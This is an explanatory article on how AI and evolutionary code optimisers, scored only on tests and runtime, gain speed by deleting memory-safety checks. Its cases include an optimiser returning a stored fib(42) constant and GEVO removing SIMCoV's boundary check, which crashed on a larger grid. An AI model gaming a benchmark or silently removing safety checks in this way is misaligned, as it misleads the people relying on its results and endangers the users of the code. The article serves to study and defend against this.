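# Specification gaming by AI code optimisers that trade memory safety for speed

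## How AI code search works and what safety checks do

LLM-driven code search is a way to speed up software with little human labour. A large language model (LLM) proposes versions of a program, called candidates, and an evaluator tests and times them. A rule called the fitness function turns each candidate's measured results into a score, and the best candidates become starting points for the next round. Companies run such searches on data-centre schedulers, on Java servers and, very often, on kernels, which are functions that run on a graphics processor (GPU) in many parallel threads.

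Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on a stated objective without doing what its author wanted. Miretskiy, Nalla and colleagues describe a harmless case at the monitoring company Datadog in *From hand-tuned Go to self-optimizing code*. An optimiser timed only on the 42nd Fibonacci number wrote a function that returned that number as a stored constant. Specification gaming is less harmless when it affects memory safety, the property that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use, while that memory is valid. Small checks that run alongside the useful work provide part of this safety, and most of them take some time.

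### The search loop

The current wave of these systems began with AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its predecessor, FunSearch, could evolve only a single Python function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can evolve whole files in any language.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in detail. The user supplies a working program, however crude, and marks with comments the blocks that the model may rewrite. The user also supplies a function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers to maximise. On each turn, the software draws a parent program from a database and puts it into a prompt with a few other past programs as inspiration, along with all their scores. The model returns edits, each giving a passage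 to find and its replacement. The software applies the edits to the parent, runs `evaluate` on the resulting child, and stores the child with its scores. Easy test cases can come first, so that the software rejects poor candidates before running more demanding tests. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, because a search that built only on the best program would soon stop producing new approaches.

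If the language needs compiling, the system compiles each program before scoring it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database.

Google announced the general release of AlphaEvolve as a commercial product in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Google provides the models, the database and the prompts. The customer is responsible for designing the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer therefore decides what counts as a better program, and a quality the evaluator does not measure remains only if the model happens to keep it.

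*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) sorts LLM optimisers into two overlapping families: searches over a population of programs, like AlphaEvolve, and agents that, like a human performance engineer, read measurements and revise one piece of code. KernelArc, a system from the Belgian research centre imec, is closer to the second family, though it can run several agents side by side. In *KernelArc*, Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) had a single agent spend eight hours on one task, multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The agent started from a naive textbook kernel, looked at the current code and its timings, guessed at the bottleneck, and edited the kernel. A separate program called the guard, rather than the agent, judges each edit. It runs quick checks for malformed code, then runs the candidate on the GPU, tests its output on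 every case and measures how long it takes. If the candidate passes every case and beats the best so far by a set margin, it becomes the new best. A correct candidate that comes close may stay as the working copy, but if a candidate is wrong or slower than that, the guard restores the previous best.

Over those eight hours, 17 accepted changes raised throughput from 4.6 to 766 trillion operations per second, 3.2% above Nvidia's own library measured the same way. This result covers one matrix size on one chip, and the agent had a detailed human-written playbook to guide it. Kundu and colleagues do not claim that the agent beats the library in general.

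They write the aim of the search as

k* = arg max S(k), subject to C(k, w) = 1 for every w in W

Here k is a kernel, W is the set of test cases, and C(k, w) equals 1 when the kernel passes case w. S is the speed score, for instance the inverse of the average time over all cases. A kernel that fails one case is out, however fast it runs. This is a hard gate, a condition that a candidate must meet to be scored at all. *Beyond Experience* (2026) uses a softer form:

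F(x) = (C(x), −L(x))

C(x) is now the fraction of tests that candidate x passes, and L(x) is its running time. The search compares C first and uses L only to break ties, so a kernel that passes 99 of 100 tests in a microsecond loses to one that passes all 100 in a second. ForgeKernel, a system from November 2026 (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), likewise times a candidate only after its output has matched the expected output within a set tolerance. In all three systems, "correct" means passing a finite list of tests, and neither formula contains a term for memory safety.

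Evaluators for code that doesn't run on GPUs can include more kinds of checks. *CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes optimising Java code at Salesforce, using an evaluator that combined a build check, unit tests, performance tests, static analysis (automatic inspection of the code without running it) and a review by a language model. It reports an average speedup of 15.22 times over seven functions, but one function sped up 90 times and the other six averaged about 2.7 times.

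Most candidates in such a search contribute nothing to the final program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each on mathematical and competitive-programming tasks. The typical winning program was only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

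### Two senses of "learning"

In AlphaEvolve and KernelArc, the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, do not change during a run, so the model itself does not learn to write faster code. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AlphaEvolve, describing it as purely an inference-time pipeline. The search improves the stock of programs that it keeps and shows to the model again. Some systems also keep notes, which are included as text in the model's prompt. KernelArc stores short records of what worked and what failed, and ForgeKernel carries a file of hardware knowledge from one run to the next.

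Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model writes a program, the evaluator returns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. *CUDA Agent* (2026) and *AMDKernelVault* (2026) both apply this to GPU kernels. The *AMDKernelVault* reward adds up credit for compiling, credit for correct output and a capped speedup term, so that an anomalous timing cannot dominate the training.

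ThetaEvolve can search for better code and train the model doing the search at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested it with small open models on open mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Runs with reinforcement learning did better than those without it, and the trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not been trained on.

In a search with fixed weights, a program that drops a safety check stays in that run's database and in any code someone ships from it. Under reinforcement learning, the model could learn to drop safety checks and do the same in other people's code. Wang and colleagues showed such carry-over only for useful search skills, so for safety checks it remains an inference.

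### Bounds checks

Rust is convenient for examples because it aims at memory safety and requires programmers to mark the places that go without its guarantees. An array `xs` of three numbers has positions 0, 1 and 2. When a program evaluates `xs[i]`, it first compares `i` with the array's length. This comparison is called a bounds check. If `i` is 5, the check fails and the program panics, meaning it stops with an error message that points to that line. Stopping may cause an outage on a server, but it prevents the invalid memory access.

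Without the check, the program reads from the place where a sixth number would have been. That place may hold an unrelated variable or someone's password, or it may be memory that the operating system does not let the program access. A write to the same place can silently corrupt other data. *Motivations*, a page from Google's Rust course, quotes two Google engineers who attributed 90% of vulnerabilities to three kinds of error and named out-of-bounds access like this as the most frequent.

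A compiler can safely leave out a bounds check if it can prove, before the program runs, that the index will always be valid. Miretskiy and colleagues looked at the machine code of a heavily used text-validation function in Go, another language with automatic checks, and found two calls per loop iteration to the routine that stops the program on a bad index. They rearranged the loop until the compiler could make this proof, and it then left the checks out. Together with a few other changes, this made the function 25% faster.

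The other way is to tell the compiler not to check. Google's *Unsafe is sometimes useful* (2026), also teaching material, compares two functions that add up an array. `iter_sum` uses an iterator, Rust's standard way of walking through a collection. `fast_sum` counts an index upwards and, inside an `unsafe` block, fetches each number with `get_unchecked`, which skips the bounds check. The program runs both on the numbers from 0 to 999,999 and confirms that the sums agree. `fast_sum` is sound because its loop continues only while the index is below the array's length.

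Skipping bounds checks may also add risk without making the code faster. Google warns that only a benchmark can show whether the unchecked version is faster, and that with iterators the compiler can usually drop the checks anyway. The notes suggest showing the class that both functions compile to identical machine code.

### Unwrap checks

In Rust, a lookup that might find nothing returns an `Option`, which holds either a value or the marker `None`. The program has to extract the value before using it. For example, `ages.get("Ada").unwrap()` looks up Ada in a table and extracts her age. The call to `unwrap` includes the unwrap check, which makes the program panic at that line if the table has no entry for Ada.

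The variant `unwrap_unchecked` skips the test. It gives the same answer when Ada is in the table, but if she is missing, the program continues with a meaningless value for her age, and the damage may appear much later in code unrelated to the table.

### Locks, barriers and data races

Synchronisation covers the locks, barriers and atomic operations that make parallel threads wait for each other or see each other's work. For example, two threads might each add one to a shared counter that stands at 10. Each thread reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. If both read 10 before either has written, both write 11 and one addition is lost. A lock lets only one thread at a time carry out these steps, so the second thread reads 11 and writes 12. KernelArc's own agents take a lock before they access their shared notes, for the same reason.

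GPU threads usually synchronise with a barrier. For example, each thread in a group copies one number into a small shared memory, waits at the barrier until all the copies are done, and then reads the number its neighbour copied. Without the barrier, a thread may read its neighbour's slot too early and get whatever was left there.

Unlike the other checks, locks and barriers do not trigger a panic when something goes wrong. They make threads wait, and threads that use them wrongly can wait forever. Without them, a program's result can depend on timing, so it may give the right answer a thousand times and then a wrong one. Legitimate tuning also reduces waiting. For example, Kundu and colleagues list a relaxed wait setting among the last refinements of their matrix kernel.

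The counter without a lock is a data race. Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions* defines a data race as two or more threads accessing the same memory at the same time, where at least one access is a write and at least one is unsynchronised. Rust's ordinary rules prevent data races but not race conditions in general, because the result can still depend on which thread gets there first even when every access is properly locked.

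### Undefined behaviour, and why safe languages allow unchecked code

Out-of-bounds reads and data races are both undefined behaviour, which means the language makes no guarantees about what the program will do. This is worse than a wrong answer because the compiler may optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens. According to Rust's documentation of `get_unchecked`, a bad index is undefined behaviour even if the program never uses the result. Suppose a function fetches item `i` without a check and then tests whether `i` is within the array. Because the fetch is legal only if `i` is valid, the compiler may treat the later test as redundant and delete it, even though a programmer wrote it on purpose.

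No compiler can verify everything, so even a language built for safety has to permit some unverified code. Rust's *unsafe keyword* lists the main uses of such code as wrapping libraries written in other languages, working directly with hardware, and building features that Rust lacks. Programmers also use it for speed. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* explains that the keyword permits only five extra actions, including following a raw pointer and calling a function marked unsafe, and leaves Rust's other checks on.

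Using `unsafe` makes the programmer, rather than the compiler, responsible for ensuring that the index is in range or that Ada is in the table. The condition becomes an unchecked assumption. The code still depends on it for safety but no longer tests it. Careful projects have rules for using `unsafe`. Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, tells its developers to write a safe version first and to add `unsafe` later only if they really need the performance, with a comment explaining why the code is sound.

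Much GPU code has no special keyword to mark the removal of a bounds check. In CUDA C++, Nvidia's language for GPU kernels, ordinary array access through a pointer has no built-in bounds check. The protection is usually a line such as `if (i < n)` that the programmer wrote, and the kernel still compiles if that line is deleted.

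## Why a score based only on runtime favours removing checks

A bounds check takes a little time on every call, but it changes the result only when the index is out of range. If no test supplies such an index, the version without the check gives the same outputs and runs slightly faster. An evaluator that tests outputs and then ranks by time will put the unchecked version first. This doesn't require any intent from the language model, since a random edit that deleted the check would score just as well.

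### Measured time and true cost

Among candidates that pass the tests, the score depends only on T, the measured time per call. Whoever runs the code also pays when something goes wrong, so the true cost per call is closer to

T + p·L

Here p is the chance that the unchecked assumption fails on a given call, and L is the extra loss from carrying on instead of stopping when it does. A checked program also loses something on a bad index, because it stops, but L excludes that loss, so p·L is zero for a candidate that keeps its check.

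In this example with invented numbers, a bad index arrives once in a billion calls and does as much harm as losing ten seconds of machine time, or ten billion nanoseconds (ns).

| Candidate | Measured time T | Expected loss p·L | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the check | 100 ns | 0 ns | 100 ns |
| Deletes the check | 97 ns | 10 ns | 107 ns |

The second candidate scores higher, although the first is better once failures are counted. Deleting the check saves 3 ns per call, but a bad index occurs about once in a billion calls, so the deletion is worthwhile only if a failure wastes less than three seconds of machine time. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a million calls with typical inputs would have only about one chance in a thousand of including a bad index.

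Very small values of p occur in practice. At Datadog, Miretskiy and colleagues examined a function that cleaned up arbitrary text and used 4.5% of a service's processor time. Fewer than 3% of its inputs contained anything beyond plain ASCII characters, and less than 0.01% of those were malformed, or fewer than three inputs in a million. The engineers made the function more than 90% faster by adding a fast path for the common case, while still handling malformed inputs correctly. A search timed and tested only on typical inputs could have reached a similar speed by dropping the handling of malformed text.

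The extreme case is the stored Fibonacci answer from BitsEvolve, Datadog's optimiser. The benchmark called only `fib(42)`, and the function used slow recursion for any other argument. Miretskiy and colleagues blame the benchmark, since the optimiser had done exactly what they asked. The same system also discovered fast doubling, a much better general method for computing Fibonacci numbers. Inputs other than 42 had no effect on the benchmark score, just as the inputs that a bounds check exists for have no effect when a test suite contains no bad indices.

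Datadog has since made its benchmarks more realistic. *Grounding Agent-Driven Code Optimization in Production Telemetry* (Bejda and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system in which one agent samples real calls from running services, builds a benchmark from them, and revises it until the breakdown of processor time closely matches the one in production. A second agent, which cannot edit the benchmark, then optimises the code. It found speedups of 4% to 82% on eight functions that engineers had already tuned by hand.

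A benchmark like this would have prevented the `fib(42)` answer. It protects rare inputs less well, because the system discards any branch that takes under 1% of the function's processor time. Malformed text that arrives three times in a million calls would normally fall far below that threshold. The second agent also runs the service's ordinary tests, so protection for rare inputs depends on whether someone has written tests for them.

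### Edits that leave test results unchanged

Searches of this kind need many edits that pass the tests, and ordinary programs have plenty. In *GEVO*, Liou, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe an optimiser that evolved GPU code through random edits, without a language model. They cite earlier findings that 20 to 40% of random edits have no observable effect on a program's behaviour, even in code that the tests execute. These findings led them to search among the edits that pass the tests for ones that make the program faster.

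*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the first measurements of how often programs still pass their tests after random edits. The researchers randomly copied, deleted or swapped statements or machine instructions in 22 programs, but only in places that the tests reached. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test, and the share was at least 21.2% for every original program. Poor testing does not fully explain this, because four small sorting programs whose tests executed every statement still passed every test after between 21 and 30% of the edits.

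Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, repeated the experiment on six widely used Java libraries. Of 98,225 altered programs that compiled, 23.9% passed all the tests. Among those made by deleting code, 22.5% passed. The number of tests that ran a given statement explained almost none of the variation in the pass rate. In one case, Harrand and colleagues replaced the body of a function with a line that returned its input unchanged. The test cases that ran the function called it about 6,000 times in total, and all 624 passed.

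Additions passed even more often than deletions, at 52%, so the tests alone do not favour removing checks. Schulte and colleagues applied 250 random edits in succession to a sorting program, keeping only those that passed the tests, and on average the program grew longer. A score based on runtime does favour removal, because adding a check usually slows the program and deleting one may speed it up, even if both edits pass the tests.

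These figures describe random edits, and language models edit differently. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for alternative versions of code blocks in a Java video library. With their better prompt, 292 of 645 edits passed the tests, against 91 of 967 random statement edits. In a follow-up, *Large Language Model Based Mutations in Genetic Improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI model produced test-passing edits 77% of the time.

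On the other hand, language models seldom simply delete code. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) had models write altered programs for judging the quality of a test suite, and deletions made up less than 6% of the output for every method that used a language model. Neither line of work asked the model for speed, so the results don't show how often a model drops checks when someone asks it for faster code. A model can also drop a check while rewriting the block around it, which would count as a replacement. The 2023 experiment gives one hint that crude edits still matter, because the language model found more speedups but the largest came from random statement edits, which include deletion.

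### A theorem about what a score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. For software, two of these might be speed and memory safety. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits them jointly, so once the limit is reached, increasing one attribute means reducing another. A machine is given a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum.

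Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If memory safety were still above its floor, the machine could give up a little safety and use the room this frees under the constraint to gain a little speed. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that such an end state need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable.

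The second theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

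"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed that is scored on advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not on diversity or the well-being of the community. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The early gains are real, which may make the later losses easy to miss.

Code search fits some of these assumptions better than others. The score omits memory safety only in part. A candidate that crashes during a test fails, so the score covers safe behaviour on the tested inputs but not on any others.

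The trade-off exists only for checks that take measurable time. If the compiler has already removed a check, deleting it from the source doesn't make the program faster. Very small speedups may not count either, because some evaluators, including KernelArc's, require a new best candidate to beat the previous best by a set margin.

Complete optimisation is the assumption that fits real searches worst. They stop after a limited number of rounds, and their winning programs may stay close to the starting program, as in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded. The model also relies on small, continuous trade-offs, whereas a check is either present or absent. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction in which a runtime score pushes a search than of how far the search will go. How bad the worst outcome can be depends on the program. A batch job on trusted data might at worst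 produce a wrong number, while a failure in a server that holds passwords could do much more damage.

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to make the machine hold the omitted attributes constant, so that a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility does. In code search, this would mean rejecting any edit that weakens a check, which some evaluators approximate with gates or penalties. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even when it includes every attribute people care about.

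### How much time checks take

The incentive to delete a check is only as large as the time the check takes. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports the broadest measurement of that time. C++ does not normally check array bounds, so Google switched its production servers to a hardened version of the standard library that checks every access to common data structures. The hardened version also checks that an optional value is present before the program uses it, as Rust's unwrap does. The average performance overhead across Google's services was 0.30%. Slides published by LLVM (2025), the compiler project that includes the library, give the number of production services as about 100,000.

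Google attributes the low figure to the compiler, which removes checks it can show to be redundant, and to the library's efficient design. The processor also reduces the time added by the remaining checks. *The Case for Writing Network Drivers in High-Level Programming Languages* (2019) compared a Rust driver with a C driver that had no bounds checks, and found that the checks were the main reason the Rust driver was slower. But a modern processor predicts the result of each check and continues working before the result is available. Because the checks almost always pass, the processor mispredicted only 0.2 to 0.3% of branches, which hid much of the time the checks took.

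Averages hide large differences in how much time programs save when bounds checks are removed. In *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance*, Davis, Pai and Palit (2026) compiled Rust programs once normally and once with a modified compiler that leaves out bounds checks. The table gives running times on an AMD processor as multiples of the equivalent C program's time. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the Rust program's running time saved by removing the checks.

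| Program | With checks | Without checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | 2.93 | 0.99 | 66% |
| Merge sort (iterative) | 1.44 | 0.91 | 37% |
| PageRank | 1.40 | 1.24 | 11% |
| Matrix multiplication (indexed) | 1.86 | 1.67 | 10% |
| Depth-first search | 1.05 | 0.97 | 8% |
| Quicksort | 1.02 | 0.96 | 6% |
| Binary search | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1% |

Selection sort slowed down so much because one redundant bounds check stopped the compiler from unrolling the loop. Unrolling means handling several items per pass, and compilers often use it to speed up short loops. Without it, the program executed far more instructions per item. Quicksort ran about 60% more conditional branches than its C version but was almost as fast, because the processor predicted those branches well.

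Both sets of numbers are sound, but they come from different kinds of code. Google averaged over whole services, where most code does not index arrays in tight loops, while Davis and colleagues chose several of their programs to stress the checks. An optimiser's usual targets are closer to those programs, because engineers point it at the functions that use the most processor time. Google still allows explicitly unchecked access in a handful of performance-critical places, after careful review. For most code, then, deleting a check earns almost no reward, but in the hot loops where these searches run, it can earn more than any other available change.

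### When deleting a check is sound

Many checks can be removed without any loss of safety. If p is zero, only T matters, and the score ranks the candidates correctly. Harrand and colleagues give an example from a text library. A function that centres a string first checks whether the padding text is empty and, if so, substitutes a space. It then calls two other functions that each make the same check. The first check is therefore redundant, and the code still passes its tests without it. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 test-passing variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Three differed only in an equivalent or redundant condition.

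Rewriting code safely can also make it faster than deleting its checks does. In experiments by Davis and colleagues, indexed matrix multiplication still took 1.67 times as long as the C version even with its checks removed. A version written with iterators, which need almost no bounds checks, took 0.95 times as long as the C version and kept Rust's guarantees. A score based on runtime would rank the iterator version higher, provided that the search found it.

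Davis and colleagues also recovered the time lost in selection sort with a compiler pass that makes two copies of a loop. Before the loop starts, the program tests once whether every index will be in range. If so, it runs the copy without checks; otherwise it runs the original, which panics as before. Selection sort's runtime fell from 2.95 to 1.00 times that of C, and merge sort's from 1.43 to 0.91. Deleting the checks outright had given practically the same speeds.

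The compiler pass removes a check from the loop only where an earlier test has shown it to be unnecessary. A search that deletes the same check relies only on test results, which look the same whether p is zero or one in a billion. Google's rollout gives some idea of how often p is above zero in mature code. The new checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and fixing them cut the rate of segmentation faults (crashes caused by invalid memory access) by 30%. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. But the codebase has hundreds of millions of lines, so the great majority of checks guard accesses that are already correct. Deleting any one check is therefore probably harmless, but deleting many without knowing which ones matter is risky.

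Google found hundreds of these bugs by turning the checks on in its existing tests, which had been passing despite making invalid accesses. A candidate that keeps the check stops with an error and fails such a test, but may pass if the check is removed. In a runtime-only search, removing the check then has a second advantage besides speed.

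## Removing bounds checks and unwrap checks

Once a check is removed, the program still relies on its condition but no longer tests it. Other code or a person then has to make sure the condition holds on every call, and often nobody knows they are responsible for this.

### What unchecked code relies on

Code without checks often depends on six conditions. Someone is supposed to guarantee each one, but any of them can fail in ordinary ways.

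| Condition | Who has to guarantee it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The index is in range | The code that computes the index | An off-by-one error, or a subtraction that goes below zero |
| The array is as large as expected | Whoever allocates it or passes it in | A different problem size, a short last row, an empty list |
| A value is present | The code that fills the table or variable | A missing key, a failed read, steps in an unexpected order |
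| The memory holds initialised data | The code that allocates and fills it | An early exit that leaves a buffer half full |
| The input is well formed | The parser or the sender | A damaged file, an attacker, a new data format |
| The caller follows the rules | Every present and future caller | New code whose author never read the rules |

Rust's *Working with Unsafe* gives a short function that does its own bounds check. It compares `idx` with the array's length, fetches the element with `get_unchecked` if the index is smaller, and otherwise returns `None`. The function is sound, meaning that safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour by calling it. Changing `<` to `<=` makes it unsound, because an index equal to the length then passes the check and the program reads one element past the end. The comparison is outside the `unsafe` block, so a reviewer who looks only at changes inside such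 blocks would miss this edit.

Sometimes no part of the program compares the index with the array's size. *UnsafeChecker* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unsound Rust code, describes a case from a 2025 security advisory in which functions in the library wrflib extract bytes at a given offset by adding the offset to a pointer without sufficient bounds checks. The tool's test set contains 53 known faults. Of these, 25 involve access outside an array or other block of memory, 13 involve a length or other state that no longer matches the data, and 11 involve uninitialised memory. The set was built to test the tool, so it is not a survey of Rust code, but it shows that experienced programmers also get these conditions wrong.

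An unwrap check keeps the program's behaviour defined when a value is missing. *Language guarantees*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, contrasts unwrapping `None`, which is well defined because the program panics, with following a null pointer, which is undefined behaviour. Unwrapping `None` without the check is also undefined. In the comments of a small Rust library that provides an unchecked unwrap, Robinson (2020) makes the caller responsible for ensuring that the value is there. A caller can do this if, for example, the program adds every user to a table at log-in and looks up only logged-in users. The guarantee fails if someone later adds a feature that also looks up users who have never logged in.

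Initialising a buffer with zeros is unnecessary only if the program overwrites every slot before reading it. If one path through the program skips a slot, the program reads leftover data there, which is undefined behaviour in Rust. Initialisation takes time, so it looks like wasted work to anyone who only times the program.

The condition on callers is hard to maintain because new callers can be added. Rust's *behavior considered undefined* makes whoever writes `unsafe` code responsible for any safe code that interacts with it. The code is unsound if any safe caller could trigger undefined behaviour, even if no existing caller does. Rustmax's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact* gives the example of `BTreeMap`, Rust's sorted table, which contains unsafe code. The table orders its keys with a comparison function that the user may have written, and a careless one might put A before B, B before C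 and C before A. The table may then fail to find entries, but it must still never access invalid memory.

A program can also enforce such a condition by controlling what calls the code. Chen and Nalla's *Closing the verification loop, Part 2* describes an optimiser at Datadog that builds one customer's settings into a function as constants. The function would give wrong results for anyone else, so the server stores it under that customer and those settings and uses it only for matching data.

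*Undefined Behavior*, a set of lecture slides by Back at Virginia Tech, uses a C example to show how far the damage can spread when a condition fails. A memory allocator was supposed to abort on requests of up to 1,024 bytes and pass larger ones to a search routine. That routine contained a loop that read past the end of an array. Such a read is undefined behaviour, so the compiler assumed that it never happens. It inferred that the routine never runs, and therefore that no request is ever larger than 1,024 bytes. It then compiled the allocator into a function that aborts on every request.

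### The deleted boundary check in SIMCoV

The best-documented case of an optimiser deleting a bounds check involved no language model. In *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022) ran GEVO, the optimiser based on random edits, on SIMCoV, a program that simulates how the virus behind COVID-19 spreads through a lung. SIMCoV divides a slice of tissue into a grid and gives each grid point its own GPU thread. On every step, virus and inflammatory signals spread between neighbouring points, so each thread adds up values from the points around its own. Because a point at the edge has no neighbours on one side, the program checks whether a neighbour lies inside the grid before reading its value.

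GEVO edits a program in the compiler's intermediate form, between source code and machine code. It copies, deletes, moves, replaces or swaps instructions at random, and combines edits from different versions. Each generation held 256 versions, and the four best passed unchanged into the next. The search on SIMCoV lasted two days, or about 130 generations. GEVO ran each version on a 100 by 100 grid for 2,500 steps, discarded any that failed, and scored the others only by how long their kernels took to run.

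SIMCoV had no test suite, so the researchers used the original program's output as the reference. This output varied slightly between runs, even with a fixed random seed, because two immune cells can compete for the same grid point and the GPU's scheduling determines which one gets it. According to *Evolving to Find Optimizations Humans Miss*, the longer journal version from 2024, Liou, Awan and colleagues allowed for this by running the original ten times and calculating the mean and variance of each quantity at each grid point. A new version passed if its values differed from the mean by no more than three times the variance.

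GEVO disabled the boundary check by removing several conditional branches. This change alone made the simulation 20% faster, out of a total improvement of 29% on the same GPU. The gain surprised the researchers until they found that 31% of the kernel's instructions were for the boundary comparison. On a 100 by 100 grid, only 396 of the 10,000 points lie on the edge and need that comparison.

After the search, the researchers ran the winning program on a held-out test, a grid of 2,500 by 2,500 points. It crashed with a segmentation fault, which they traced to the missing boundary check.

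The small tests did exercise this check, since every step included 396 edge points with neighbours outside the grid, yet the version without the check still passed. Its reads outside the grid must have landed in memory the program could access, and the values there must have kept the results within the tolerance. Some of these reads may have stayed inside the array. If the program stores the grid row by row, for example, reading past the end of one row returns the first value of the next, which is valid memory but the wrong neighbour. The tolerance was necessary for a program with random timing, but it may also have hidden small errors of this kind.

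A larger grid in the search itself would have exposed the fault, but it would also have slowed the search. GEVO reruns its tests for every version it considers, and the held-out grid has 625 times as many points as the one used in the search. Liou and colleagues regard larger held-out tests as a routine part of their method, and in this case those tests caught the fault.

The researchers then repaired the program by hand. They added a border of zeros around the grid, so a thread at the edge reads and adds a zero, which has the same effect as skipping the neighbour. The padded version kept a 14% improvement and needed very little extra memory, since a border one point wide adds about 10,000 points to the large grid's 6.25 million. The padded code still has no bounds check, and it doesn't need one as long as threads read only one point beyond the edge and nothing writes to the border.

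The safe version therefore kept about two thirds of the original gain, which GEVO's search helped to find. SIMCoV's developer said the optimisations showed how to change the algorithm to perform better at scale. But GEVO produced only the unsafe version, and people who understood the program added the padding that made it safe.

Compilers can also speed up grid code soundly without padding. *Opt* (2016), which presents a language for optimisation problems in graphics, describes a common method in which the compiler generates one version of the code with bounds checks for the border and another without them for the interior. This works less well on GPUs, which run threads in groups of 32, because one border point makes its whole group use the slower version. Two of the four groups in a row of 100 points contain an edge, compared with two of 79 in a row of 2,500. *Opt* also loads image data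 through the GPU's texture hardware, which can do the bounds check automatically.

### Other safeguards that GEVO removed

GEVO's deletions did not always cause faults. In the early version of ADEPT, a library that compares DNA or protein sequences, GEVO deleted a region that zeroed shared memory, along with the barriers there. The program became about thirty times faster, because every thread had been repeatedly zeroing the same memory and waiting for the others to do the same. No other edit compensated for the missing zeros, and a human expert who had tuned the library by hand had removed the same region. Liou and colleagues searched with 30,000 pairs of sequences, kept another 4.6 million for the final validation, and required every result to be exactly right. This is much stronger evidence than the SIMCoV tests, but it still covers only the sequences in the test data.

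The 2024 paper adds a case that depends on well-formed input. oxDNA is a mature program for simulating DNA molecules. More than half of GEVO's 489 edits to it changed copies of functions from Nvidia's mathematical library. Most of the edits to sine and cosine disabled code that limits rounding errors and runs only for angles above 105,615. Liou and colleagues checked all the values oxDNA passed to its sine functions and found none above that limit. When they disabled this code in the sine function by hand, oxDNA ran 4.7% faster.

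Some of oxDNA's cosine calls do receive larger angles, and the researchers think this is probably why GEVO left certain cosine calls untouched. The small test seems to have stopped GEVO from removing code the program needed, because a wrong cosine would change the output enough to fail. In SIMCoV, reading outside the grid did not change the output enough to fail the test.

Scanning the inputs is a sensible precaution that GEVO's score did not require. The scan establishes the condition only for the simulations that the researchers checked. Anyone simulating a different system would have to scan again or restore the code, although the worst outcome here is an inaccurate number rather than an invalid memory access.

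### How people have removed checks

Programmers also remove checks for speed, and their justifications vary. Engineers at Datadog first tried AI coding tools, whose suggestions were correct but gave no measurable gain. They then rearranged a Go loop by hand, which made it run 25% faster, and left the compiler to decide whether the checks could be removed. If they had made a mistake, the compiler would have kept the checks, and the function would have been slower but still safe. According to Miretskiy and colleagues, the change cut processor use in the affected services by 0.75%, worth tens of thousands of dollars a year.

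BitsEvolve, Datadog's optimiser, did less well on this function at first. The engineers then added the machine-code pattern of the bounds checks to its instructions and explained why it mattered, and BitsEvolve produced an implementation that matched theirs line for line. A search can therefore find the sound version of this optimisation, at least when someone who already knows the answer guides it. Using Go also helped, because its ordinary indexing has no unchecked form that the search could have used instead.

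An optimiser can also safely rely on typical inputs if only the speed depends on them. In a later project at the company, an optimiser made tag normalisation 22% faster by adding a fast path for plain ASCII text. Ahmed and Bejda explain in *Why AI code optimization needs production-grounded benchmarks* that the gain depends on the mix of inputs in production, where about a quarter of tags contain capital letters. If that mix changes, the code loses some of the speedup but remains safe.

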